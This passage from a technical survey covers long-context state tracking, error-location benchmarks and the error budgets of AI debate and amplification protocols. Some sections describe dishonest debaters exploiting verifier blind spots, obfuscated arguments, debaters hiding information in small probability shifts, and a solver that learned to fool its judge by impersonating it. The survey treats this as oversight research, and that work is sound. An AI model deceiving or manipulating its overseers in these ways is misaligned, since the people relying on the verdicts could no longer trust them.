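When the models could reason and received all the words in one turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. Without reasoning, none of the models tested could add more than six. These models are from 2025. The task is easier than tracking swaps because the order of the additions does not matter.

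Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate per step fits the data badly. Their explanation is that small errors in attention add up along the text, and the model gives a wrong answer once the total crosses a threshold. This leads to a formula for accuracy a on a task of length c:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here r measures the noise per token, q is roughly the number of plausible wrong answers, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this formula with a constant error rate for a model that is right 90% of the time at length 100.

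| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 81% | 44% |
| 400 | 66% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 2% |

A designer who tested only at length 50 would think the model with accumulating errors was better. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with three models, usually with 200 samples at each length. The formula fitted most tasks well but failed completely on one. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that no theory can yet predict how performance declines over long tasks. It is safest to test at several lengths, including the longest the scheme will use.

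### Right answers, wrong steps and unfinished runs

The same runs can yield very different scores depending on what the tester counts. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on written arithmetic procedures in which each step combines two earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the latest ones.

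The researchers also checked each written step against the model's own earlier values, so that one mistake did not make every later step count as wrong. On this measure, models got through 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step one. Checking only the final answer would have missed some of these errors, because seven of the ten models that usually showed their work reached the right answer despite a wrong step in 12% to 20% of cases. Other failures had little to do with tracking. In the longest procedures, 43% of wrong answers were marked wrong because the program could not find an answer in the required format.

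Unfinished runs matter even more in tests with many tool calls. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could compute an MD5 hash, a short code derived from a message. This took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a result, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced no result, some because the researchers stopped them during development. The success rate is 20% if all 105 runs are counted.

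The setup also affected the result. The model could do the task only if its reasoning from earlier turns stayed in its context. When Pai and Xian removed this reasoning, or moved the same words into the model's visible messages, most runs broke down within the first 24 calls. A designer should therefore run the test with the same provider and software that the scheme will use.

### Lookup queries

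OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is the best-known test of finding one of several similar items. The model is given a long conversation in which the same request appears several times, each time with a different reply, and has to reproduce a particular reply, such as the third. Searching by content finds all the matching requests, so the model also has to know their order.

Scores have risen quickly. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* leaderboard shows GPT-5 at 95.2% for two matching requests in about 128,000 tokens, while the next best model listed scored 76.1%. The large laboratories now use a harder version, MRCR v2, with eight matching requests. For conversations of a million tokens, the vendor blog CodingFleet gives these figures from 2026:

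| Model | One hidden item | Eight hidden items | MRCR v2, eight matching requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 74% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 56% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 99% | 89% | 26.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR v2, so its successor did much worse. These figures are second-hand, and the models are no longer the newest. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) also warns against comparing MRCR v2 scores from different sources because, for example, OpenAI ran its models at a very high reasoning setting. Still, we would expect a gap like Gemini's if finding items by content were much easier than telling them apart by position.

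Even the eight-request version only requires counting to eight. A debate may require finding entry 400 in a transcript with a thousand similar entries, so a designer has to build a longer test. It should use the same kind of address as the scheme, whether an ordinal position, a label or a quotation. When the model gives a wrong entry, the designer should record how far it is from the right one. Errors of one or two places suggest miscounting, which labels could fix, while a distant entry with the same words suggests the address was ambiguous.

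### Location queries

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of finding errors in written solutions. It followed BIG-Bench Mistake, which Tyen and colleagues used in 2023. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level. A model, acting as judge, has to identify the earliest wrong step or say that there is none.

Three to five mathematicians labelled each solution. ProcessBench excludes about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few labellers agreed, so the remaining cases are probably clearer than average. The solutions are also short, averaging five to nine steps, and most of the errors come early. A good score on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on transcripts with hundreds of steps.

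The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones. A judge with 90% accuracy on correct solutions and 30% on faulty ones scores 45%, and one that always answers "no error" scores zero. Not every test includes correct solutions. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), one version of the prompt tells the model that its answer is wrong and that it must name a step, while another lets it answer that no step is wrong. The second version is more realistic because an overseer usually does not know whether there is an error.

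For agents, the best-known test is Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive mistake. In the original results, models found the right step in 25.5% of cases in one part of the test and 8.8% in the other. Naming the right agent is much easier. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 6.9%.

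#### What counts as the faulty step

Tests differ in how they define the error to be found. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics solution in which step 2 misstates the height an object falls from, and step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the final number. The paper labels step 2 as the error because it contains the first false statement. Someone looking for the decisive mistake would choose step 7.

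In cross-examination, debater B may name any entry that does not follow from the entries it depends on, so a test for this protocol should accept either step. The simplest way to score an answer is to carry out the step the model named and check whether the entry is wrong.

Some failures have no faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed customer-service runs and looked for the first action after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained such an action. In most of the others, the agent gave up too early, and the researchers labelled the point where it stopped.

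#### Getting the right step for the wrong reason

Because so many labels fall at the end, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in Naagarajan and Streif's runs. They recommend comparing every method with rules that always name the first, middle or last step, and reporting only the gain over the best of these. If the best rule finds 67% of the faulty steps, a judge that finds 70% would score 3 points. Several published methods still clearly beat the best rule on other tests, but the methods Naagarajan and Streif tried did no better than the best rule on runs where the agent gave up.

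Inserting errors lets a tester know for certain where they are, but it can also leave traces in the text. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of the runs from two agent systems. It could not have compared a step with earlier ones, so it must have detected something unusual in the text. GPT-4.1 found the error in only 58.8% of the runs from one of these systems. The paper suggests also reporting a judge's accuracy on the runs that the simple classifier gets wrong.

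A cup-game transcript avoids both problems if the program spreads the false entries evenly over the steps and writes every entry in the same form. For transcripts in ordinary language, a designer can have one model rewrite both the true and the false steps, then check whether a classifier that sees only one step at a time can still tell them apart.

A judge can also identify the step that contains a mistake without understanding the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that picked out the faulty step 2 in a solution to a handshake puzzle but then changed the answer to 22, when the true answer was 12. The researchers therefore count a step as found only if the judge's correction leads to a valid solution. This stricter rule suits debates in which B has to explain the objection to a verifier.

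#### Near misses

Judges often come close to the right step. In the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of software-engineering failures and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. In *VERSE* (2026), a model looked for faults that researchers had inserted into 1,354 runs. When the fault was a deleted edit, the model named the exact step in only 4.4% of cases but came within one step in 87.8%, mostly because it named the message just after the gap.

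A near miss can lose a debate, but a judge that gets close is still useful. A designer can have a model check the named step and the three steps on each side of it, one at a time. With GPT-5.5, these seven steps would include the faulty one in about half of the runs.

### How many trials a claim needs

A model with error rate ε makes no mistakes in n independent trials with probability (1 − ε)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below ε, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/ε trials without a mistake. If the model makes one mistake, the tester needs about 4.7/ε trials.

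| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

Small samples support only weak claims. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a program that flags faulty tool calls raised no false alarms in 21 clean cases, but notes that its true false-alarm rate could still be about 13%.

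It is safer to ask one question about each transcript and count each transcript, rather than each swap, as a trial. Claude Opus 5.5 solved all five of Lee's documents, which had 1,000 room swaps each. Counted as five trials, this result is consistent with failing on up to 45% of such documents. Counted as 5,000 trials of one swap each, it would put the error rate below 0.06% per swap, but only if the errors were independent, and the long-run studies suggest they are not.

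#### Random steps and chosen steps

These figures apply to steps drawn at random. A dishonest debater will look for the steps the model gets wrong, and a random sample can easily miss them. Before the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves and found no move it got wrong both times, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. A random sample of 10,000 moves would miss a single bad move among a million 99% of the time.

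A designer can search for such steps by running the model on every step of some transcripts, then rerunning it ten times on each step it gets wrong. If the model fails most of the reruns, a debater could exploit that step, and the designer should test many more like it. Another model can play the dishonest debater, with a reward for each step it finds that the first model gets wrong.

#### Accuracy by step number

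Errors can also cluster at particular places in a transcript. In seven of Pai and Xian's longer MD5 runs, the model skipped rounds 40 through 47. An average over all 64 rounds would not show this, so a designer should report accuracy separately for different parts of the transcript.

Testing each range of a transcript separately takes more trials. If a 1,000-step transcript is divided into ten ranges, 299 trials without a mistake in one range rule out an error rate of 1% there with 95% confidence. Covering all ten ranges takes 2,990 trials, about as many as ruling out an error rate of 0.1% for the whole transcript. To be 95% confident about all ten ranges at once, the designer would need 528 trials without a mistake in each.

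## Calculating how much error a scheme can bear

Suppose a model gets one query in a thousand wrong on a test. Whether a scheme can work with that model depends on how many answers the scheme combines and whether later steps can correct a mistake. The recurrences and worked numbers below are original derivations from simple assumptions unless attributed to a named paper.

### How amplification multiplies errors

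Let e(d) be the chance that X is wrong on a question d levels above the oracle, which never errs. The overseer answers a question at level d + 1 by combining two answers from level d, so the result can be wrong only if at least one of those answers is. The chance of that is at most 2e(d), whether or not the errors are independent. Distillation then adds a chance δ that X fails to reproduce the combined answer. This gives

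e(d + 1) ≤ 2e(d) + δ,

and, since e(0) = 0,

e(d) ≤ (2^d − 1)δ.

The question σ^13(1) from the amplification example is at level 3, so its bound is 7δ, one δ for each of the seven questions that full splitting produces.

| Levels | Steps covered | Bound on X's error if δ = 0.1% | Largest δ that keeps the bound at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.7% | 1 in 140 |
| 6 | 64 | 6.3% | 1 in 1,260 |
| 9 | 512 | 51.1% | 1 in 10,220 |
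| 10 | 1,024 | No guarantee | 1 in 20,460 |
| 20 | About a million | No guarantee | 1 in 21 million |

Splitting makes the tree shallow but doesn't lower the accuracy required. For a tree of twenty levels to cover a million steps, δ has to be about as small as the per-step error of a model that takes the steps one by one.

The accuracy curves that Christiano and colleagues plotted follow the same pattern, with a small loss at each distillation and another at each level. Three things can make the loss larger than in the table. If H', which imitates the overseer, also errs, its error rate adds to δ. If each question needs three answers instead of two, six levels multiply δ by 364 instead of 63. And if H asks a rare kind of question ten times as often as it came up in training, X's errors on that kind count ten times as much.

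In the 2018 experiments, H could also detect some of X's errors. In the shortest-path task, if X named a first vertex that was not next to the starting point, H answered "?" instead of using it. Permutation powering has no such check, because every item in the set is a possible answer.

### Few questions about a long run

A halving debate over a computation of 2^20 steps needs only twenty middle states from debater A. If A has a 0.1% chance of getting each state wrong, independently of the others, A will make at least one error in 2.0% of debates (1 − 0.999^20).

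That would be tolerable, but the middle states come from a run of the whole process. If A makes one mistake per million updates, the chance of at least one mistake in the run is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^(2^20) ≈ 65%.

If no later step undoes a mistake, the first middle state, after 524,288 steps, is wrong 41% of the time. Reducing that to 0.1% would require A to make no more than one mistake in about 520 million updates. A designer who would accept a 5% chance of a mistake anywhere in the run needs an error rate of one in 20 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 60 million test updates without a mistake.

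### Mistakes that later steps erase

These figures treat every mistake as permanent. That is correct for swaps, because two balls in different places stay in different places after any further swaps. In an overwriting process, however, a later value can replace the mistake. The following support ticket transcript contains one mistake.

| Step | Update | True status | A's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
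| 1 | Set to open | Open | Open |
| 2 | Set to pending | Pending | Open |
| 3 | Set to solved | Solved | Solved |

A is right that the ticket ends up solved. But in the cross-examination protocol, B can name step 2, and the verifier will carry out that step, find that the entry should be "pending" and reject A's claim. An honest debater with the right answer loses because of a slip that didn't affect the answer. Halving doesn't prevent this, since B can steer the debate to the slip if B knows where it is.

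We can roughly estimate how often this would happen from the StateBench sensitivity figures, a median of 8% of steps for overwriting and about 75% for swaps. If A's slips changed the result at those rates, a run of 2^20 steps with one slip per million would give a wrong result 8% of the time for overwriting and 54% for swaps. An opponent who found every slip would win 65% of the debates in both cases.

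One remedy is to let A correct the named entry and rerun the process from there, so that B wins only if the final result changes. The designer has to limit the number of corrections, or a dishonest A could replace each lie with a new one. If an honest A makes about one slip per run, five corrections would be enough for 99.9% of honest runs, but they would also give a dishonest A up to six attempts to get a false step past B.

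Amplification benefits from overwriting without any change to the rules. Suppose the second half of a process overwrites the value in question with probability w, so that a mistake about the first half no longer matters. Then

e(d + 1) ≤ (2 − w)e(d) + δ.

If w is 1, the error grows by only δ per level, and twenty levels at δ = 0.1% give at most 2%.

### Voting and shared errors

A debater can run each update several times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is wrong with probability p and the attempts are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability about 3p², and a majority of five with probability about 10p³. But repeating an attempt doesn't help if the model misreads the step the same way every time. The table shows the chance of at least one wrong state in 2^20 steps when p is 0.1%, depending on how many of the errors are shared by all the votes.

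| Votes per step | No shared errors | One error in 10,000 shared | One error in 100 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 11% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.004% | 10% | 100% |

More votes cannot reduce the error rate below the level set by shared errors. The puzzle experiments described earlier reached this limit when extra votes only confirmed a wrong move.

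For amplification, there is a threshold. Suppose H takes enough votes on each subquestion to remove all the independent errors, but a share s of X's errors is common to every vote. The recurrence becomes

e(d + 1) ≤ 2s·e(d) + δ.

If s is below one half, the error levels off at δ/(1 − 2s), which is 0.2% for s = 25% and δ = 0.1%. If s is above one half, the error still grows exponentially, but more slowly. With s = 75%, the bound is 2.1% at six levels and gives no guarantee at twenty.

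A distilled model is probably well above the threshold. Its errors come from its weights, so it will tend to repeat a wrong answer when asked the same question again. Asking different questions is more promising than repeating one. For example, H could compute σ^13(1) once from two sixth powers and once from a fourth and a ninth power, then compare the results.

### When human judgement is uncertain

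So far every query has had one right answer. But people often disagree about whether a clause is fair or a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for such questions treats the oracle's answer as random. At each step, A states a probability instead of a fact. In their caffeine example, A might say there is a 75% probability that a rater would find a particular study flawed.

1. A states the probability p that the next entry in the transcript is "yes".
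2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a fresh copy of the other. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, which leaves a number z.
3. The entry is "yes" if z is at most p, and "no" otherwise.
4. B can stop the debate and dispute p. If B never does, A's last entry is the result.
5. If B stops the debate, the verifier puts the disputed question to human raters r times. A loses if the share of "yes" answers differs from p by 1/(4d) or more, where d is a number that sets the tolerance.

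A single honest random number is enough to make z uniformly random, so neither debater can rig the draw.

Small misjudgements at every step could add up to a different result, so the theorem requires a process that limits their effect. Let M^O be the result of process M when the raters' answers follow the probabilities in O, with 1 for "yes". The process is K-Lipschitz if, for any other set of probabilities O′,

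|P(M^O = 1) − P(M^O′ = 1)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

K depends on how the judgements combine to give the result, which also determines whether a slip is harmless. If each judgement overwrites the last, only the final one counts and K is about 1. If a single wrong judgement anywhere can change the result, as with swaps, K can be as large as the number of steps. For a majority vote over 99 evenly balanced judgements, K is about 8.

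Theorem 6.2 sets d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192d² ln 100. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent. For K = 1, the verifier's tolerance is 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points, and r is about 19.9 million. For the majority of 99, r is about 1.3 billion. The verifier's work grows with K², so the protocol saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

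Nobody optimised these constants. Replacing the paper's tail bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, is alone enough to cut the number of samples from 19.9 million to 3.3 million. The *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked version of the proof, uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt. But no change of constants will reduce the number to a handful of raters. About 540 answers are enough to estimate a share to within 5 percentage points 98% of the time. With that precision and K = 1, under the same argument, the probability of the final result could shift by up to 40 points, which leaves no guarantee.

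The honest debaters have to estimate probabilities even more precisely, because they do so at every step. In the proof, each draws about 80 million samples per step for 2^20 steps and K = 1. The samples come from the model's own prediction of human judgement, so drawing more of them doesn't correct any bias in that prediction.

A 60% win rate is also too low for a single debate to settle a question. If debates were independent, taking the majority verdict of about 130 of them would bring the error below 1%. But if an honest debater misjudges the raters in the same way each time, majority voting won't remove that error.

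The tolerance that protects honest debaters also lets a debater pursue other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a debater that shifts its stated probabilities by too little to lose. The shifts can carry information about something unrelated to the question, and the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their remedy is to check for differences that persist over many rounds, which requires extra work from the verifier.

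### When nobody can find the faulty step

The calculations so far assume that an honest B can find a false step by running the process carefully enough. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, where this assumption fails because both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can tell which step is wrong.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also find the factors.

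A debater can defend any false statement F by picking a statement P that is about as likely to be true as false, and claiming both that P is true and that P implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if P is false and the second if P is true. The debater can split both claims again in a similar way, and after twenty rounds there are about a million claims, one of them false. A verifier who checked a thousand at random would find the false one only 0.1% of the time.

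Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain why factoring is harder than testing for factors. They were more worried by their experiments, in which people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters could build arguments of this kind for every problem studied, and they looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments were long too. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

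They concluded that debate can be trusted only where checking claims at random would work. This requires an argument that is either small enough for random checks to find a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Amplification has the same weakness, because an overseer may split a question into subquestions that X cannot answer, and the resulting tree of answers can look just like a good one.

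A cup-game transcript is not obfuscated in this sense, because anyone who can follow the swaps can find the false entry. A weak B can still end up in the same position. If an agent's run ends with an account balance that disagrees with the bank's, B can infer that the transcript contains a mistake. But if B cannot check enough entries to find the mistake, it can only assign each entry a small chance of being wrong.

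### Estimating instead of locating

The rules of prover-estimator debate allow that kind of statement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the protocol, which was first published in 2025. Debater A, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. Debater B, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

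1. A answers the main question with yes or no.
2. B gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random with that probability, and A earns a small reward if the draw matches A's answer.
3. A says whether B's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. B gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
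5. The protocol draws one combination at random from B's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. If the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction A named, A gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, A loses it.
6. A picks one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat with it as the new claim.
7. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the protocol compares this verdict with B's probability in the same way.

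The game is zero-sum, so B loses whatever A gains. Rewards grow by a factor ρ each round, so that the human verdict counts most.

Suppose A's argument has 100 basic claims, in ten groups of ten, with one false claim that neither debater can find. B says that the main conclusion is false and that exactly one group contains the flaw, with each group equally likely, so each group has a 90% chance of being sound. A picks a group, and B spreads its 10% chance of containing the flaw evenly over its ten claims, so each claim has a 99% chance of being true. If A says that 99% is too low, A gains 0.01 the 99 times in 100 that the human finds the claim true, and loses 0.99 the one time the human finds it false. A's average gain is therefore zero, even though B hasn't answered a location query.

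If A knew where the flaw was, it could steer the debate there and collect a large reward by saying that B's estimate was too high. The proof rules this out by giving B access to everything A can compute, so B can use what A knows in its estimates.

#### The stability assumption

An honest A faces the opposite problem, because B can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. A can overcome this only if the argument is stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim flips with probability at most ε, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρε. The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The 2026 version uses each subclaim's marginal probability of flipping.

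If two thirds of the studies on a drug are favourable, ρ is 4, because a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If 50 out of 99 are favourable, ρ is 50, because an error in any one of the 50 could change the result.

Theorem 6.1 guarantees an honest A an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d rounds if the splits are stable and A can answer every subclaim correctly. It also guarantees that, for any A, some B can limit A's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions A answers correctly. This limit doesn't require stability, so instability can make the protocol reject good arguments but not accept bad ones.

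B no longer has to find the flaw or solve the hard subclaims, and A no longer has to write out a complete argument. But A still has to know the answer to every subclaim it might make, which for a long process means knowing the state at every step it might mention. The theorem shows that a suitable B exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing B needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. B's computation also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That is a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so A can split each claim into only a few parts.

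#### What stability means for a chain of updates

Splitting a process of exact updates in half gives the claim that both halves are correct. An error in either half makes the claim false, so ρ is 2. With d = 20 rounds, ρ^d is about a million, and an honest A's guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs around ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal, which here is about as many debates as the process has steps.

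Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proved in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that even the cleverest protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim if it treats human judgement as a black box, where ρ is the value for the best available way of splitting the claim. Halving with honest debaters who run every step is consistent with this limit, because the debaters do about a million steps of work themselves.

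Li and colleagues also give a simpler protocol that reaches the limit. A splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. B then either shows that the split is too sensitive, in which case A loses, or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. If A falsely says that two thirds of the studies support a drug, at least a quarter of the studies it lists as supporting the drug must not do so, and B will find a lie at least one time in four by picking from that list at random. For every individual question, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The earlier protocol's guarantee holds only on average, and its B has to adapt to each particular A.

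The saving is large when the evidence is robust. Suppose an argument has three levels, and at each level a claim rests on 99 others, two thirds of which support it. The argument then rests on 970,299 basic claims. B's chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 64, so 191 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability.

Slips by an honest A then matter again. If B's random path reaches one in 0.1% of debates, A will lose at least one of the 191 debates 17% of the time. A rule that rejects A after a single loss is therefore too strict. The designer would have to allow an occasional loss and run more debates to compensate.

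### When the honest debater is the weaker one

All of these guarantees assume that the honest side is capable enough. The deterministic protocols assume that it can run every step, the protocol for uncertain judgement assumes that it can predict the raters, and prover-estimator debate lets B consult A's strategy. The prover-estimator guarantee doesn't apply if B is a weaker model that can't consult that strategy.

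Making the opponent B better at finding slips also makes an honest A lose more often. If A makes one slip per million updates over 2^20 steps, a B that finds a quarter of the slips wins 23% of debates, and a B that finds all of them wins 65%.

An opponent that knows which kinds of step an honest B checks poorly can put its errors there, so B's miss rate on its worst kind of step matters more than its average miss rate.

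A debate can still reward honesty when both sides make many errors. In the example of a million steps, honest work wins at least 35% of the time, so lying is the better strategy only if B misses more than 35% of well-placed lies. B must miss far fewer false results before anyone can trust the verdict. If half of the debaters lie, and B misses 5% of false results, whether they come from lies or from slips that carry through to the end, only 81% of the results that survive the debate are true. A designer might accept that rate for a training signal but not for deciding whether to sign a contract.

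A weaker debater can catch up by taking a majority vote over repeated attempts at each step, as long as its errors are independent. Nine votes per step reduce an error rate of 1% to about one in 80 million, nearly as low as five votes achieve from 0.1%. Voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes on every attempt. To deal with such mistakes, it is better to make both debaters copies of one model, so that B can recognise whatever A can, and to leave exact updates to a program that both sides accept. A model may still be better at building an argument than at finding the flaw in one, so the designer should measure both skills even when the debaters are identical.

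## How oversight experiments have handled these queries

A debate that halves the disputed span each round would take eight rounds to search a 200-step agent run. Researchers have tested decomposition and debate with language models since 2021, but mostly on tasks that don't require searching a long record. For a designer, the useful facts about each experiment are how deeply it split the task, how it referred to steps, where it kept the state, and whether any failure came from state tracking or positional indexing.

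### Summarizing novels piece by piece

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels that averaged over 100,000 words, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into chunks and kept track of their positions. The model summarized every chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on, with up to three levels of splitting. To carry the story forward, each call also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

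The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, and two people read each book and rated the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries of individual pieces, because errors from every level ended up in the final text.

Some errors came from missing state. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with themes that build up through details too minor to survive in a chapter summary, which could be at most 384 tokens long.

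Length was less of a problem, since a model trained only on the first 10 to 13 chunks and the summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. This supports the earlier advice to use calls of a fixed size, because every call in the tree has the same form. Training at the higher levels was harder, and the last full-tree model was worse than the one before it.

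### Debates over stories and exam questions

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, with 150 words per argument. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

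| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser arguing for an assigned answer (consultancy) | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A quoted passage can be found by matching its words, so nobody had to look it up by number. The debates weren't recursive either, because each round added arguments about the same question rather than moving to a smaller one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models on the same kind of task, again with a judge who saw the story only through quotations.

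*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of two-choice questions, with 128 questions from each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, which included school mathematics and short logic problems, it had little or no advantage over the judge alone. Changing the number of turns had little effect, but the extra turns didn't narrow the question, so this result provides little evidence about recursive debate.

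In a progress update, Anthropic (2023) described debates that deliberately avoided recursion, with a single linear transcript instead of a tree of subquestions and a judge who evaluates the entire argument. The researchers expected this design to be less brittle, but accepted that some questions would be extremely resource-intensive to resolve and others might be impossible. These questions probably include disputes about a process too long for the judge to read.

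### Debate experiments of 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies with human judges also used claims that need no state tracking. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

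Experiments on code reintroduce state tracking, although within a single model's reasoning. If a critic offers an input on which a program supposedly fails, the judge has to work out what the program does with that input. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this kind of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. The judge saw the problem, a proposed answer and the critic's opinion of it. On a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Removing the rebuttals had almost no effect on the results.

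In the two pairs without a gain, the judges checked less when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B and found that it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It apparently skipped the state query and summarized what the critic had said. But the critics in these two pairs were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so more checking might not have helped.

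#### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest training experiment among these. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers.

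The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. So even after the critic had found a real mistake, the judge might have to do the full calculation itself, whereas under the halving protocol one false step settles the dispute. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this extra work removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

Problems with lookup appeared when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. A program like the one in the story debates would have caught the invented quotations. Almost all of the critic's valid objections were about things the solver had copied wrongly. Adding a rebuttal by the solver made the weakened judge more reliable.

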